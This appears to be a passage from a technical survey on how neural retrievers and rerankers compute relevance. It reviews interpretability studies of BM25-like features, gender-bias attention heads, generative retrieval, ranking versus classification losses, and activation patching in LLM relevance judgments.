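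An experiment with images suggests that BM25 suits vocabularies well outside text retrieval. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) trained an SAE on an image encoder's vectors for small patches of each picture. The resulting 18,432 "visual words" also have very uneven frequencies. Scoring them with BM25 put a correct match among the first 200 results for at least 99.3% of queries on each of seven benchmarks. An image encoder has no query words to count, so it is unlikely to have learned BM25.

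Han and colleagues also found that a dot product did about as well as BM25 once they kept only the 16 strongest visual words per image. They think this filter removes the very common features that IDF would otherwise suppress. When they let 128 features be active in every patch, the share of queries with a correct first result fell from 51% to 4% on a collection of bird photographs. They say almost every feature then occurs in almost every image, so IDF gives them all nearly the same weight.

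BM25 doesn't suit every sparse vocabulary, though. SPLADE is a neural retriever that learns a weight for each word in BERT's vocabulary, including words that don't occur in the text. On the same five datasets, it scored 0.568 with its usual dot product and 0.455 with BM25. Its training already sets the weights for a dot product, so BM25 probably distorts them. BM25 seems to help when features are sparse, differ widely in frequency and have no suitable weights of their own. A retriever's vocabulary can have these properties even if the retriever doesn't compute BM25.

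#### The control that would tell

BERT's poor result shows that a good vocabulary requires more than general language training. Clavié and colleagues take it to confirm that the necessary information comes from retrieval training. But they report only BM25 scores for BERT, so it is unclear whether BM25 suits a trained retriever's features better than it suits BERT's.

A fuller control would apply the whole procedure to one retriever at three stages: with random weights, after general language training, and after retrieval training. At each stage, researchers would compare BM25 with a dot product on the same features. If BM25 had a similar advantage at every stage, the advantage would come from word frequencies that any text network preserves. If the advantage appeared only after retrieval training, that training would explain why the features behave like terms.

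Even that result would concern the vocabulary, not the retriever's formula. To test the formula, researchers could compare BM25's ranking on the features with the retriever's own ranking for each query, instead of with human judgments. They could also append "snowfall" to a document once, twice and three times and track the matching feature in the final embedding. If the retriever works like BM25, the feature's activation should rise less with each repetition, and activations should be larger for rare words than for common ones.

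An SAE on the final embedding couldn't show how the network produced the feature activations. It might reveal a strong "snowfall" feature in a document's vector, but not whether attention heads such as TAS-B's 0.9 and 1.6 produced it. Researchers could test this with patching by measuring the change in the feature's activation instead of the change in the score.

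## Signals with no counterpart in classical formulas

BM25 ignores word order, style and truth. If changing one of these changes a ranker's score while the classical signals stay the same, the ranker must be responding to something other than those signals, though possibly only to soft matches with related words.

### Order, style and facts

*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) tested rankers on pairs of texts that differ mainly in one property. A pair counts as +1 if the text with the property scores clearly higher, −1 if clearly lower, and 0 if the gap is probably too small to affect a ranking. The table gives averages for BM25, four neural rankers and Word Mover's Distance (WMD), which compares texts only by the similarity of their individual word vectors. T5-large reads query and document together, and ANCE is a bi-encoder.

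| Property | BM25 | WMD | BERT cross-encoder | T5-large | ColBERT | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant, with equal term frequencies | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Original word order, not shuffled | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Original sentence order, not shuffled | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Fluent, not clumsy | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
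| Formal, not informal | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Correct place name, not a wrong one | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The first row is good evidence that neural rankers use more than word counts, but it doesn't show what else they use. The second is weaker evidence that they use word order, because WMD can't detect word order and still scores 0.21. The shuffling must have changed something else too, perhaps how the text splits into words. Shuffling whole sentences avoids this problem, but its effect is much smaller, and a preference for early text could explain it.

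The last row seems to reflect factual knowledge, and MacAvaney and colleagues conclude that T5 and ColBERT use some. But WMD does as well as ColBERT without any stored facts. The vector for "Paris" is probably closer to that for "France" than the vector for "Madrid" is, so a soft match with the question can favour the right answer.

Some sensitivities depend on the random seed used in training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained the BERT cross-encoder with five different seeds, then tested the effect of removing common words and punctuation from the documents. The effect ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, so some copies scored the stripped text higher and others scored it lower.

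None of these tests can locate a signal inside a ranker. Shuffling the words of a passage about a flooded river bank might lower its score because some component detects bad word order, or because "bank" is no longer near "river" and the vector for "bank" therefore matches the query less well. Researchers could separate these explanations by patching between two texts with the same words in different orders, but the patching studies of TAS-B and MiniLM edited single words.

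### Predictable text and favoured documents

Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, may be an internal counterpart to fluency. In an experiment in *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Llama 2 rewrote documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and got higher scores from ANCE. The paper treats this as a causal effect on the grounds that the meaning stays the same. But a more random rewrite is also more likely to lose a detail or a useful word, which could also lower its score.

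*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) gives evidence against the perplexity explanation. For the retrievers E5 and Contriever, the passage that was more predictable to the retriever's own encoder got the higher score about as often as chance, or less often. Fine-tuning did, however, change how much these retrievers favoured text written by language models. Perplexity is therefore not yet established as a signal that retrievers use.

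Neural retrievers' preference for LLM-generated text may come from the relevance labels used in training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that passages marked relevant differ from others in fluency and in the rarity of their words. It measures rarity by a passage's median IDF. IDF is a classical quantity, but this use of it would be new, because BM25 only uses the IDF of words that match the query.

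Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, tested a more general version of this idea. They looked for a relevance prior, a signal that makes some documents score higher whatever the query is. A bi-encoder can easily represent one. If *q̄* is the average query vector, then

$$q\cdot d=\bar q\cdot d+(q-\bar q)\cdot d$$

The first term depends only on the document. Unlike a constant added to every score for a query, it can change the ranking.

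To show that training can create such a prior, Valentini and colleagues put the marker "[X]" in front of 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. After fine-tuning on this data, retrievers were worse at finding relevant documents without the marker, but BM25 was not.

A linear classifier trained on the document embeddings of an existing retriever, a version of BGE, could separate relevant documents from the rest in several collections, even for documents it hadn't been trained on. In others, such as the nutrition collection NFCorpus, it was near chance. Classifiers for three retrievers gave the same documents correlated scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.69. Fine-tuning made relevant documents easier to separate on most datasets, so the signal doesn't come only from general language training.

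The embeddings therefore encode the prior. To test whether it affects retrieval, Valentini and colleagues paired Wikipedia paragraphs from the top and bottom tenths of the prior, matched them on other features, and had a language model write queries for each. All three retrievers found the high-prior paragraphs much more easily. BM25 has no document prior but still showed a smaller gap, so some of the difference probably comes from the paragraphs or the generated queries. Removing the classifier's direction from the embeddings would test more directly whether the retrievers use the prior. Some classical search systems already included document priors by design.

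### Gendered words

There is evidence from inside the network for a gender signal. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff used a dataset of 118 queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document. Every document has a female, a male and a neutral version. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the relevant document explains why nursing is a great career choice for women, for men or for "you". BM25 would score the female and male versions equally, since they have the same length and the query contains neither "women" nor "men".

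The five bi-encoders tested scored many documents about the same in all versions, but they tended to score gendered versions below neutral ones, and female versions below male ones. Three of the models, including TAS-B, are based on DistilBERT, and the others are based on BERT and MiniLM.

Activation patching showed an effect at the gendered words from the first layer on, which was inevitable because the versions differ only in those words. Path patching was more informative, tracing the effect in TAS-B to last-layer heads 5.3 and 5.11, which were also the strongest in the other two DistilBERT models. The corresponding heads in the BERT model were 11.3 and 11.11. In MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads.

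The researchers counted a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Noise alone would put a few heads past that threshold, but not the same heads in separately trained models. The repeated head numbers may come from a shared origin, since DistilBERT's developers started it from a copy of every second layer of BERT. If so, these heads probably had a similar role before any of the models learned to rank.

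#### Overlap with term matching

These heads attend more to query words in relevant documents, which is part of the evidence that they also carry term matches. But a bi-encoder's heads have no access to the query, so they may be attending to words that are important to the document, which in a relevant document are often query words.

The gender heads in TAS-B differ from those that earlier work linked to term frequency, but the two signals could still share a path, because later heads can use the output of earlier ones. Path patching on documents with an extra query term would show whether the term-frequency signal also passes through heads 5.3 and 5.11.

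Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff describe the heads as general collection points, not a dedicated gender circuit. Swapping other pairs of words, such as "French" and "Spanish", would be a useful control. If the same heads responded, they would have no special connection with gender. Soft matching could also explain part of the preference, if "men" and "women" differ in how closely they match words such as "nurse".

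#### Reducing the bias

Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the score differences, most of all between male and female versions. This ablation failed to close the largest gaps in documents whose neutral word was also in the query, and its effect was more uniform after the researchers excluded those documents.

The researchers also tried steering, which meant adding a vector to the activations during processing. The vector was the average difference in activations between two versions, multiplied by a number between −5 and 5. Adding it to the embeddings of gendered words shrank the gap between male and female versions whether the multiplier was positive or negative. This is probably because adding the same large vector to both words makes their original difference small by comparison. For example, the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) are 0.57 apart after each is rescaled to length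 1, as a transformer roughly does. If we add (0, 3) to both before rescaling, they are only 0.06 apart. The researchers can't rule out that this kind of steering only adds noise.

Steering the last-layer heads instead moved the preference towards female or male versions, depending on the sign. This gives more control, but removing the bias still requires finding the right strength. The test used only 100 documents from the dataset that also supplied the steering vectors, and the paper doesn't report how much either method harms ranking.

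Patching gendered wording inside the network changes the score, which shows that these bi-encoders use it. Researchers know only part of how the models compute its effect. The route they traced covers the last two layers, and preliminary results suggest that MLP layers, which they didn't trace, also contribute.

### Ranking without the document's text

Generative retrieval models receive only a query and output a document identifier, so everything they use about documents must be in their weights. In *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, Reusch and Belinkov (2025) trained several such models from T5-large. An encoder processes the query, and a 24-layer decoder attends to the encoder's output through cross-attention. Each document has its own token, and the logits of these tokens give the ranking.

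One experiment tested whether the encoder stores documents by training four models, each without ten of the documents, and combining their encoders with the decoder of a model trained on all of them. Seven or eight of the ten missing documents still ranked first. Even with an encoder that had no retrieval training, the right document stayed first for most queries. The knowledge of particular documents must therefore be mainly in the decoder.

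Next, they replaced each type of component with its average output. For the model trained on the largest collection, the table shows how many of the queries it had answered correctly no longer had the right document in first place:

| Component replaced | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Cross-attention | 16% | 53% | 51% |
| MLP layers | 3% | 17% | 71% |

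Reusch and Belinkov divide the process into three stages. The first prepares the decoder in much the same way for every query. In the second, cross-attention brings in information about the query. In the third, more of this information arrives, and the MLP layers turn it into document scores. When they kept only cross-attention from layer 7 on and the MLP layers from layer 18 on, averaging or removing everything else, the models retained 78% to 94% of their original success at rank 1.

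The cross-attention outputs resemble words related to the query. For a question about a football championship, one head's output was closest to "football", "soccer" and "NFL". This looks like query expansion, the old practice of adding related words to a query. The last MLP layers then contribute

$$\sum_i a_i(q)\,(u_d\cdot o_i)$$

to the score of document *d*, apart from rescaling. Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron *i*, *o*<sub>i</sub> is the vector it adds to the stream, and *u*<sub>d</sub> is the output vector of the document's token. A BM25 index has the same form, with a stored weight for every pair of term and document. But a neuron need not stand for a term, and the weights can't be ordinary term frequencies. In the standard set-up, the models read at most 32 tokens of each document during training, so they never saw how often a word occurs in the rest.

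Reusch and Belinkov think the last stage most probably links the query to the document, because retrieval training changed that stage's MLP layers most. A later experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Editing for New Document Integration in Generative Information Retrieval*, complicates this. They edited MLP layers in a similar decoder to add new documents, whose identifiers were sequences of tokens. Editing layers 14 to 18 put the right document first for 68.6% of queries, almost as many as full retraining (69.3%). Editing layers 18 to 22 did so for only 53.6%.

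The best place to add a link is therefore mostly before the third stage. This doesn't refute the account, because an edit in layer 14 can act through later layers, and the place where researchers can add a link isn't necessarily where training put it. The stages are well supported as a rough description of the computation, but the signals that the final neurons respond to are still unknown.

### New in kind or better estimates?

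Three other signals are harder to classify, because each changes one part of a classical formula. Leaving out saturation and length, we can write

$$s(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q} w_t\sum_{j}\text{sim}(t,d_j)\,p_j$$

where *d*<sub>j</sub> is the word at position *j* of the document. This is TF-IDF if *w*<sub>t</sub> is the term's IDF, sim is 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, and every *p*<sub>j</sub> is 1.

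**Soft matching** replaces the all-or-nothing similarity of exact matching with a learned one. It is new by the strict definition, but it serves the same purpose as TF, which is to estimate how much of the document is about the term. BM25 isn't tied to words either, since Clavié and colleagues ran it on SAE features. Soft matching differs in kind from classical formulas when the similarity depends on context. If "bank" matches "river" in one passage but not in another, no fixed table of word similarities can reproduce the score. MiniLM uses soft matches, and its matching heads have been identified. The evidence for context-dependent matching comes mostly from attention patterns.

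**Reweighting by the rest of the query**, which MiniLM's query contextualization heads seem to perform, changes *w*<sub>t</sub>. IDF is a crude estimate of how much a word matters, and the other query words can improve it. "Who" matters little in most questions but a lot in "the who tour dates". This is a better estimate of a classical quantity unless the weights also depend on the document, a question that Lu and colleagues left open. Researchers could test this with four documents of equal length that contain both of two query words, only the first, only the second, or neither:

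$$s_{\text{both}}-s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{second}}+s_{\text{neither}}$$

BM25 always gives zero here. A clearly positive value would mean that the ranker gives extra credit for finding the words together.

**Preference for early text** changes *p*<sub>j</sub>. Fayyaz and colleagues moved the sentence with the answer to different places in a document, and dense retrievers consistently scored the document highest when that sentence came first. Position is a new input because it isn't a function of TF, IDF or length. Its role is less new, since early position can stand in for a title, and search engines have long given extra weight to title matches.

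Not every model has this preference. *PosIR* reports how much small changes at each position affect scores in 3,131 long documents with the answer near the middle. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was most sensitive near the beginning, while NV-Embed-v2 had low sensitivity throughout the first fifth. The preference therefore seems to be learned from particular data, as Yu and colleagues also found, rather than a general improvement on TF. The sensitivities don't show which model components produce the preference.

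### What axioms can't find

The evidence for classical signals is better partly because researchers have looked for them more often. Van Marken and Petcu date retrieval axioms back to 1994, and researchers studying neural rankers have turned these axioms into text edits, such as appending a query term to a document. Patching finds only components that react to the edit, so researchers using the term-frequency axiom TFC1 could find a complete circuit for term frequency and miss a fluency signal that matters more for the ranking.

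Axioms also influence how researchers name the components they find. If adding another "snowfall" to a document activates a head, one study might call it a term-frequency head. If swapping "men" for "women" activates the same head, another study might call it a gender head. Both labels describe the edit, while the head may pass on any important word. *ABNIRML* covers many more properties than the axioms do, but its designers also had to think of each one first.

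A search for new signals without preset hypotheses would start from the ranker's own scores. Valentini and colleagues did something similar for training labels. They gave a language model pairs of documents, one judged relevant and one unjudged, asked it to describe the difference, and checked whether the description held beyond the sample. No retrieval axiom covers the differences they found. Relevant documents tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or very technical texts often went unjudged.

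The same approach could work inside a ranker. Researchers could collect pairs of documents with the same length and the same count of every query term but very different scores for the same query. *ABNIRML* already has 31,619 pairs with equal term frequencies and different relevance. Researchers could then look for activations or SAE features that consistently separate the higher-scoring documents from the lower-scoring ones, without deciding beforehand what those features should mean.

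With thousands of features, some would separate the pairs by chance, so the candidates would also have to separate pairs from new queries. Researchers would then need to describe each surviving feature, write small edits that change only the property described, and patch the feature to see whether it carries the effect. Soft matches would probably dominate the first results, so the pairs should also have similar soft-TF. This search could still miss signals, because an SAE may not capture them all and a language model may not be able to put every difference into words.

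## How ranking differs from classification inside a model

A search of this kind would compare documents for the same query, because those are the only comparisons a ranker has to get right. A classifier must instead put every item on the correct side of a boundary θ that is the same for all queries:

$$s(q,d)>\theta \quad\text{exactly when } d \text{ is relevant to } q$$

A ranker only needs, for each query separately,

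$$s(q,d_1)>s(q,d_2)\quad\text{whenever } d_1 \text{ is more relevant than } d_2$$

Sentence Transformers' *MS MARCO*, a documentation page for a software library, shows how a model can rank passages well but classify them poorly. It lists the scores that the six-layer version of MiniLM gives ten passages for the query "How many people live in Berlin?" The two passages that state the population score highest, at 8.92 and 8.61. But eight of the ten scores are above zero, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of relevance above 50%. A passage about births in Berlin scores 7.60, and one about the city's boroughs scores 0.33. A yes/no classifier with its boundary at zero would therefore wrongly accept six passages. A boundary at 8.5 would work for this query but might not work for others.

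A ranker's scores don't need to be calibrated across queries, because adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change their order. Classification and ranking coincide only in the ideal case. If documents are either relevant or not, a perfect classifier also ranks perfectly, because it scores every relevant document above the boundary and every other document below it. With several grades of relevance, even a perfect yes/no classifier could misorder documents on the same side of the boundary.

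### Rankers trained as classifiers

Many rankers are trained as classifiers. According to Sentence Transformers' *Losses*, many strong MS MARCO cross-encoders were trained with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes/no classification. MiniLM ends in a classifier whose single output serves as the ranking score. Sentence Transformers' *Model Distillation* describes another method, in which a small cross-encoder learns to reproduce a larger model's raw scores. MiniLM's training may have included this. Both methods teach the model an absolute level for each score, although ranking uses only the order of the scores.

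Rankers can be calibrated even though they don't need to be. *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models* (2021) reports almost perfect calibration for BERT rankers when the test data resembled the training data and half the candidates were relevant. On different data, calibration was no longer reliable.

The difference between the losses is easiest to see for one relevant passage with score *s*₊ and one irrelevant passage with score *s*₋. The yes/no loss and the hinge loss, a common pairwise alternative, are

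$$L_{\text{yes/no}}=-\ln\sigma(s_+)-\ln\big(1-\sigma(s_-)\big),\qquad L_{\text{hinge}}=\max\big(0,\;1-(s_+-s_-)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid. If the scores are 5 and 3, the order is right by a comfortable margin and the hinge loss is zero. The yes/no loss is 3.06, almost all of it because the irrelevant passage is on the wrong side of zero. Training would continue to change the model for the sake of a boundary that no ranking depends on.

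In *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers ranking quality. They trained nine base models with six losses and three random seeds each. The fairest comparison is between the yes/no and hinge losses, which used the same way of sampling passages. On the 2019 TREC test, the 12-layer MiniLM scored an NDCG@10 of 0.684 with the yes/no loss and 0.736 with the hinge loss. The hinge loss was better for all nine base models, by 0.028 to 0.124. The team chose the learning rates and batch sizes using the yes/no loss, so the tuning didn't favour the hinge loss.

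MiniLM did better still, at 0.758, with a listwise loss that compares the relevant passage with seven irrelevant ones. That result is harder to interpret because the irrelevant passages were also more difficult. In a further experiment, Morand and colleagues used difficult passages with the simpler losses too, and the results often matched those from more elaborate training on rankings from a large language model. They concluded that the choice of irrelevant passages matters at least as much as the loss.

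#### Equal accuracy, unequal ranking

A model can also improve as a classifier without improving as much as a ranker. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using Qwen3 models as pointwise rerankers. The model either answers "True" or "False" immediately or writes out its reasoning first. In both cases, the ranking score comes from the logits at the answer.

The reasoning models ranked worse, so Chen, Liu and colleagues trained them further with a reward that depended mainly on giving the correct answer. This brought their classification accuracy up to that of direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons (three model sizes on three test sets). Their NDCG@10 was still lower in all nine, by 0.003 to 0.037, though the smallest gaps could easily be noise, since direct scoring with the 14-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.017 across seeds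 on one test set.

A model can classify documents accurately but rank them poorly. If one of 100 candidates is relevant and the model also accepts one irrelevant document and scores it higher, its accuracy is 99% but its NDCG@10 is only 0.63. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest a more specific cause, which is that written reasoning loses some of the small differences in the size of the relevance signal. A ranker needs these differences, while a classifier needs only the signal's sign.

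To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give its answer both before and after the reasoning. Ranking by the first answer gave 0.727 on the 2019 TREC test, and ranking by the second gave 0.682, although the answers were the same word. They attribute the drop to the reasoning in between. However, the first answer is still in the model's context when it generates the second. If the model copies that word, two passages it first accepted with very different confidence could get nearly equal scores. Hiding the first answer from the later tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

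By contrast, reasoning improved the ranking in Yan and colleagues' attention-based system, where the score doesn't have to pass through a single true/false answer.

### What a ranker can compare

Whether a model can compare documents at all depends on what it processes in one run:

| Type | Input to one run | Where the comparison happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The query and one document | Outside the model, when the system sorts the scores |
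| Pairwise | The query and two documents | Inside the model, after which the system combines its choices |
| Listwise | The query and many documents | Inside the model |

A pointwise ranker can't contain a component that detects whether one candidate is better than another, because its input contains only one candidate. This is true even if it was trained with a pairwise loss, which compares the scores from two separate runs to update the weights. The trained model still processes one document at a time. MiniLM and RankLlama are both pointwise in this sense.

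In pairwise and listwise prompts, attention heads can compare documents directly, and the judgment of one document can depend on the others. A pairwise model can therefore rank A above B, B above C and C above A, whereas pointwise scores always produce a consistent order. These differences follow from the inputs, but experiments are needed to determine whether pairwise models compare documents internally or grade each one separately and then compare the grades.

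### How a language model judges relevance

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) used activation patching on both pointwise and pairwise judgments. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without fine-tuning it, on 100 MS MARCO queries, each with one relevant document and one irrelevant document from BM25's top 100. They cut the longer document in each pair to the length of the shorter one so the tokens would line up.

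The pointwise prompt asks whether the document answers the query, and the pairwise prompt asks whether the first document is more relevant than the second. The correct answer is "yes" in the first run, where the relevant document is the only document or comes first. In the second run it is "no", because the irrelevant document has taken its place or the two have changed places. Liu and colleagues copied activations from the "yes" run into the "no" run. They calculated effects with the usual patching measure, in which 1 means full recovery, but used the difference between the two words' logits as the score:

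$$D=\text{logit}(\text{yes})-\text{logit}(\text{no})$$

#### Three stages

In the early layers, patching had the largest effects at the document's tokens. Patching the first MLP layer there had an effect of 0.64 for the pairwise prompt. In the middle layers, the largest effects were at the query and the instruction, which come after the document in the prompt. From layer 15 on, they were at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching the attention output of layer 15 alone at that token had an effect of 0.35 for the pointwise prompt.

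This path had to begin and end where it did, as in TAS-B. The early MLP result is also less informative than it looks. Patching the first MLP layer at every document token is close to swapping the documents, because it replaces much of the information about which words the document contains.

The middle stage is more informative. Liu and colleagues describe it as the point where the model takes in the instruction. But the query and instruction are identical in both runs, so any difference in activations at those tokens must come from the documents. The patches therefore show that information about the documents reaches these tokens and affects the answer, as we would expect if the model judges relevance there.

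Liu and colleagues found the same general progression with questions from Natural Questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

#### Relevance or the word "yes"

Heads 15.4 and 31.1 stood out at the last token. To see what they contribute, Liu and colleagues converted each head's output directly into word scores. For 31.1, which is in the final layer, the top word was consistently "yes" or "no", so this head seems to help write the answer. The top words for 15.4 looked random, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this head steers later processing.

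Three other heads, 8.11, 10.1 and 10.2, are better candidates for carrying relevance. They had the largest effects both at the query's tokens and when Liu and colleagues patched only the attention from the query to the document. Across all heads, the two effects correlated at 0.65 for the pointwise prompt and 0.82 for the pairwise one. These three heads therefore seem to work at least partly by relating the query to the document, but even their effects were only about 0.1. None of them is in layers 13 or 14, where most of Llama's CoRe heads are.

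The experiment can't fully separate the two roles, because the relevant document always goes with "yes". A head that carries relevance and a head that only promotes the word "yes" would both restore the answer. Researchers could separate them by asking whether the document fails to answer the query and using an irrelevant document, so that the correct answer is still "yes". They could then patch in a head's output from the original experiment's "yes" run. The answer should move towards "no" if the head carries relevance, and stay the same if it carries the word "yes".

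#### What the two formats share

Liu and colleagues also ranked the layers by their effects for each prompt and measured the overlap between the rankings on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). For attention, the overlap was above 0.5 everywhere except at the document tokens. For MLP layers, it was close to 0.8 at the last token but lower elsewhere. They conclude that the model has a universal mechanism for assessing relevance.

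That goes further than the evidence, because similar layers can contain different mechanisms and some of the overlap comes from asking for "yes" or "no" in both formats. In a pilot experiment, the model answered the pairwise question with "document A" or "document B" instead. The early layers gave similar results, but the late layers differed considerably at the last token. This supports the idea that the late components depend on the form of the answer, while the earlier processing is more general.

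It remains unclear whether the model compares the two documents or grades them separately, because Liu and colleagues patched both at once. Patching one at a time would show whether a document's internal grade depends on the other document.

#### Effects on ranking

To test whether these heads matter for tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages. They measured yes/no judgments by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of relevant documents that the model finds. For ranking, they used NDCG@10 on BM25's top 20 documents for each 2019 TREC query, where BM25's order scores 0.51.

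| Heads replaced | Pointwise F1 | Pointwise NDCG@10 | Pairwise F1 | Pairwise NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
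| All 80 top heads | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Replacing the last-token heads lowered pointwise F1 by 40% but NDCG@10 by only 10%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the measures have different ranges and the tasks used different documents. It is fairer to compare the last-token heads with the query heads on each measure. Replacing the last-token heads lowered pointwise F1 by 3.6 times as much as replacing the query heads, but lowered NDCG@10 by only 1.5 times as much. This suggests that the last-token heads matter more for giving the right answer than for ordering documents.

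A shift in *D* relative to the boundary could explain this. Suppose *D* is 2.0 for a relevant document and −4.0 for an irrelevant one, and some heads contribute 2.5 to the first score and −2.5 to the second. Replacing their output with its average, which is zero, leaves −0.5 and −1.5. The model now answers "no" to both, so it misclassifies the relevant document but still ranks it first. Liu and colleagues could check this by measuring how often relevant documents have a higher *D* than irrelevant ones in their yes/no test.

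Replacing all 80 heads did lower ranking quality to about the level of BM25. The heads are therefore important for both tasks, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that they are sufficient for either.

### Can classical features reproduce ColBERT's order?

In *NEAT-IR*, Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) report that classical features predict ColBERT's ordering of passages much better than its scores. They used 26 features, including BM25, IDF statistics and the positions of query words, to imitate ColBERT on 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each (48,250 pairs). A regression explained only 28% of the variance in ColBERT's scores, while a second model, trained to rank, reached an NDCG@5 of 0.99 against ColBERT's order. They conclude that classical features preserve ColBERT's rankings almost perfectly.

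Their other measure of agreement makes this hard to believe. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for random ones, was only 0.38 per query. If there were no ties, the model ordered about 69% of passage pairs as ColBERT did, compared with 50% for guessing. Sukherman and colleagues attribute the gap to NDCG's emphasis on the top positions. But mistakes at the top should then lower NDCG sharply, and a list of five has few other positions where mistakes could occur.

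The likely explanation is how they calculated NDCG. They give 0.59 as the score of a random order, which is correct if one passage has a grade of 1 and the other four have 0. But they were comparing the model with ColBERT's scores, which give every passage a value. They don't state how they turned these scores into grades. If they used them directly, and the five passages scored 26, 25, 24, 23 and 22, a random order would average

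$$\frac{24\times(1+0.631+0.5+0.431+0.387)}{26+25(0.631)+24(0.5)+23(0.431)+22(0.387)}\approx 0.98$$

Even the exact reverse of ColBERT's order would score 0.96. An NDCG@5 of 0.99 would then be only slightly better than chance and consistent with a τ of 0.38. The scores in this example are invented, so the true baseline could be lower. Shuffling the passages and recalculating NDCG with the original grades would measure it.

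For comparison, *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* reports τ values of 0.19 to 0.41 between LLM rerankers and BM25, which it calls weak correlation. The candidate lists differ, but a τ of 0.38 does not justify calling two rankings nearly identical.

Scores and order are still distinct. The regression relied most on the average IDF of the query's words and on the query's length, which are the same for all five passages. The ranking model relied more on features of the match between query and passage. Lu and colleagues' linear model had the opposite combination, a high correlation but weaker ranking, so neither measure can replace the other.

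### Comparison with circuits for language tasks

Researchers studying the best-known language circuits, such as GPT-2 small's circuit for the story about John and Mary, know the right and wrong answers in advance. The model gives both names a logit in the same run, so the difference between the two logits measures how well it does the task.

A pointwise ranker has no correct score for a single document. A score of 7 puts a document above a competitor that scores 6 but below one that scores 8, and the competitor's score comes from a separate run. To measure an effect on ranking, a researcher must make the same intervention in both runs and compare the changes. Liu and colleagues avoided this by asking the model for "yes" or "no", which gave them a correct and an incorrect word to compare when patching. However, some of the heads they found may only help to produce those words.

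The choice of texts also affects what an experiment can reveal. Lu and colleagues' one-word edits could reveal little besides matching. Liu and colleagues replaced the whole document, so every difference between relevant and irrelevant text could contribute, and their experiment can't separate the effects of matching words, topic and style.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, tested the same Llama model with different descriptions of its role. They kept the query and document fixed and changed only the opening description, for instance from a "capable" to an "unreliable" search assistant. With different negative descriptions, NDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC test ranged from 0.094 to 0.555.

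With the new contrast, patching had almost no effect at the query and document tokens, where Liu and colleagues had found clear effects. The most influential heads at the last token were 14.24 and 13.23 instead of 15.4 and 31.1. The model and the task of judging relevance were the same, but the new contrast revealed different components, so neither set of heads is "the relevance circuit" in general.

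### The missing comparison

No published study has compared the internals of a ranker with those of an otherwise matched classifier. The experiments show that the training loss affects ranking quality, that classification accuracy can improve more than ranking does, and that removing some heads seems to harm yes/no answers more than it harms ranking order. They don't show that ranking and classification use different circuits.

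Morand and colleagues have released all 162 of their models, so researchers could run Lu and colleagues' path patching on two versions of MiniLM, one trained with the yes/no loss and the other with the hinge loss. If matching and rarity followed the same path in both models, the circuit would not depend on training the ranker as a classifier.

Training also encourages the yes/no model to score relevant documents above the same boundary for every query, which the hinge model's training doesn't require. Researchers could look for components that respond only to the query and shift the scores of all its documents together. The experiment would have to patch between different queries to find them, and it should measure classification and ranking separately.
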